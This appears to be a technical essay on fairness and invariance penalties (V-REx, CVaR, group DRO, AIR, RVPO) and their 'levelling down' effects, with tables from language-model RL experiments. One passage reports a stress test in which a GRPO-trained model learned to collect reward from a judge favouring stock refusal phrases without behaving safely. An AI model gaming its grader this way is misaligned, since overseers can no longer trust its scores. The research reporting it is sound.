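This difference affects how strong the main objection is. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) criticize "levelling down", which means reaching equality by making better-off groups worse off without benefiting anyone else. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Developers can first relabel some uncertain Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. When further relabelling would reduce accuracy too much, a gap remains. The only way left to close it is to relabel some white patients as low risk, so that the system misses more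 of their cancers.

Many methods take that last step because changing predictions the model is unsure about barely affects overall accuracy, in either direction. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits and found that the tools approached parity by raising the worse group's performance and lowering the better group's. They also cite an analysis of computer vision by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in detection rates while lowering the average rate for every group. Reports usually give only the gap, which hides these losses.

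Under domain shift, only better results in a new environment can justify a loss at the better of two training hospitals. A defender of equality can justify such a loss by saying that equality has some value in itself, but nobody cares whether two training hospitals have equal risks.

### One-sided penalties

Williamson and Menon list properties that a sensible way of combining group risks should have. One is monotonicity, which means that if a model's risk is no higher than another's in every group, its overall score is no higher either. They cite a theorem that the average group risk plus a deviation is monotone exactly when the deviation never exceeds the worst group's risk minus the average.

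By the theorem, the multiplier on the standard deviation can be at most 1/√(m − 1) with m equally weighted groups, which is 1 for two groups, 0.71 for three and 0.33 for ten. Above this limit, some pattern of risks gives a group a negative weight. (Williamson and Menon exclude the standard deviation from their recommended measures on the grounds that it is not convex. It is convex in the group risks, but it can lack monotonicity.) For V-REx with two groups and error rates as the risks, the corresponding limit is β = 1.

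But RVP needs a multiplier above 2 to drop colour on Colored MNIST, and the V-REx blend starts to drop it only when β exceeds 20. Better tuning cannot solve this, because the colour rule has a lower risk than the shape rule in both training environments. Every monotone objective must therefore score colour at least as well as shape, so a penalty that rules out levelling down cannot favour shape here.

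Williamson and Menon themselves use the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages only the highest group risks. With risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the average of the worst two is 0.5. Raising a parameter α moves the objective from the plain average towards the worst group's risk, which is the group DRO objective. They tested the method on a small artificial dataset and on census data with gender as the group. Raising α reduced both accuracy and unfairness, a trade-off they call reasonable compared with two existing methods.

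Others have looked for ways to help the worst group without needless damage:

- Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates, such as a floor on the share of cancers the system must catch in each group. For a penalty on risks, the equivalent is a ceiling on each environment's risk.
- *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) argues that models in fields like healthcare should come as close to fairness as they can without unnecessary harm. Policymakers can then decide whether to degrade the model further for the sake of exact equality.
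- *Risk-averse Fair Multi-class Classification* (2025) builds monotone measures that penalise excessive group risk, for example risk above a chosen quantile, into the training of an ordinary classifier.

Penalising only the squared excess of each group's risk above the average does not make V-REx one-sided. For two groups, this penalty is exactly half the variance. Improving the better group lowers the average, which increases the worse group's excess, so the penalty still pushes the better group's risk up. The penalty is one-sided only if the average is treated as a constant.

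### Anchored prompts in language models

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* applies this idea to a language model trained by reinforcement learning, where a grader scores the model's answers. The environments are different formats of the same task. Some are multiple-choice or follow fixed rules, so a program can check the answer. Others are open-ended, including disguised versions of a harmful request, and the answers have to be judged by another model, which can be fooled.

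The paper proves that V-REx with two formats has a harmful direction of change once the penalty weight exceeds 1/g and the gradients aren't parallel. Moving in that direction lowers the objective and raises the risk of the better format, without changing the other format's risk to first order. This is the sign change derived above. Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR) replaces the variance with

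λ · (R_open − [R_anchor])²,

summed over the open formats, where the brackets mean that training treats the checkable format's risk as a constant. The penalty then puts no direct pressure on the checkable format, or anchor. The anchor can still get worse, as the paper acknowledges, because both formats use the same network.

The experiments trained Qwen-2.5-14B, an open-weight model, on a mixture of safety, moral reasoning and school mathematics. The baselines were two reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and GSPO, each alone and with a V-REx penalty. Every method used the same groups of prompts. A stronger outside model regraded the open answers. The table shows the percentage of tasks the model got right in every format. The unfamiliar prompts came from a different model and procedure.

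| Task | Prompts | GRPO | GRPO + V-REx | GRPO + AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | familiar | 71.2 | 35.4 | 84.6 |
| Safety | unfamiliar | 13.7 | 8.8 | 60.8 |
| Moral reasoning | familiar | 34.3 | 7.2 | 59.9 |
| Moral reasoning | unfamiliar | 14.7 | 3.7 | 47.8 |
| Mathematics | familiar | 64.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 |
| Mathematics | unfamiliar | 40.7 | 42.5 | 61.1 |

With GSPO, AIR raised the average on unfamiliar prompts from 30.2% to 54.8%, while V-REx lowered it to 23.2%. V-REx did little harm in mathematics. According to the paper, this is because a program can check most mathematical answers in any format, so the formats differ less in reliability.

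These results are strong evidence that plain V-REx is a poor choice in this setting, but weaker evidence about why. The accuracies pool the checkable and open formats, so they don't isolate the damage to the anchor. It is also unclear whether the V-REx runs crossed the theorem's threshold. On the safety tasks, rewards range from −2 to 3.75, so the gap is at most 5.75 and the weight would have to exceed about 0.17 to cross it. AIR used a weight of 0.0008, but its training loss was on a different scale.

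AIR's penalty also works in both directions, so when an open format scores better than the anchor, the penalty pushes its score down, on the assumption that the judge is being fooled. One stress test replaced the judge with a rule that rewarded stock refusal phrases. The model trained with ordinary GRPO learned to collect the reward without behaving safely, while the one trained with AIR still did well when a proper judge scored it. If a model were better at open questions, the same pressure would only do harm. Too large a penalty weight reduced accuracy, and the best values were between 0.0008 and 0.001.

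### Variance across rewards

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, penalise a different variance. Their grader scores each answer on several objectives at once, such as accuracy, completeness and format. Averaging the scores lets a good score on one make up for failure on another. They first standardise each score against the other answers to the same prompt, giving Z₁, …, Z_M, and then combine these in one of two ways:

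- **Explicit penalty:** the mean of the Z's minus β times their variance.
- **SoftMin:** −(1/k) · ln of the average of exp(−kZ_j).

SoftMin is close to the mean for small k and to the lowest score for large k. When the scores are close together, it is approximately the mean minus k/2 times the variance, so it looks like the same penalty.

When the scores differ more, the explicit penalty and SoftMin diverge. Suppose one answer scores 2 and −1 on two objectives, and another is worse on both, scoring −1.5 on each. With β = 1, the explicit penalty gives the first answer −1.75 and the second −1.5, so it ranks the worse answer higher. With k = 2, SoftMin gives them about −0.65 and −1.5. SoftMin is monotone because it never puts a negative weight on any score.

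Montero and colleagues trained models of three sizes on medical questions with between 5 and 17 objectives each, and tested them on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions. Each cell gives the score at the best checkpoint, then the score at the end of training, both averaged over five runs.

| Model size (parameters) | Mean of scores (GDPO) | Explicit penalty, β = 1 | SoftMin | Lowest score only |
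|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.178, 0.111 | 0.172, 0.023 | 0.180, 0.154 | 0.180, 0.136 |
| 7 billion | 0.192, 0.022 | 0.215, 0.160 | 0.214, 0.152 | 0.190, 0.041 |
| 14 billion | 0.207, 0.042 | 0.222, 0.153 | 0.254, 0.217 | 0.243, 0.157 |

This comparison comes closest to directly testing a two-sided penalty against a monotone one. At the end of training, SoftMin was clearly better than the explicit penalty for the smallest model and level with it for the middle one. SoftMin was also ahead for the largest model, but final scores varied between runs by about 0.04 with SoftMin and 0.08 with the explicit penalty. All methods did about equally well on a separate test of calling software tools, which had only two objectives.

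Both versions are sensitive to the weight. For the 7-billion model, Montero and colleagues tried many settings of k once each. Raising k from 0.5 to 2 during training gave a final score of 0.204, while raising it from 1 to 2 gave 0.000. Results also varied irregularly with β. Some of this variation is luck, since the chosen schedule averaged only 0.152 over five runs. They chose the settings on HealthBench itself, then used the same ones for the other two model sizes.

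Focusing on the weakest score can also give more weight to a bad grader. In a test where one objective's grades were corrupted at random with a probability of one half, the lowest-score method gave that objective 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, and SoftMin gave it 1.2 times. Neither method could detect that the grades were unreliable, though there was no measurable effect on HealthBench.

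### A test for supervised learning

Neither language-model experiment settles the question for ordinary supervised learning, where labels are often about equally reliable across environments and there is no obvious anchor. The choice of anchor can determine the outcome. On Colored MNIST, an AIR penalty anchored to the environment where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time would raise the other environment's risk and remove most of the model's reliance on colour, whereas anchoring to the 90% environment would leave that reliance intact.

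A useful comparison would independently vary whether a spurious feature lowers the risk in every training environment and whether one environment has noisier labels. It would train the same network with ordinary training, group DRO, V-REx, and a version of V-REx that treats the average risk as a constant and penalises only the risks above it. Each method would get the same tuning budget and no data from the test environment. The comparison would report each environment's risk on carefully relabelled examples, alongside its risk under ordinary training, because the gap between environments alone cannot show which ones got worse.

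With noisy labels and no spurious feature, V-REx should worsen performance in the clean environment, and the one-sided version should not. With a spurious feature that helps in every training environment, the one-sided version should keep the feature and fail, as group DRO does. The one-sided version is most likely to help when a feature helps on average but hurts in at least one training environment, but it would still have to beat group DRO, which is already one-sided. If it beat only V-REx, and only when the labels were noisy, ordinary training would do just as well.
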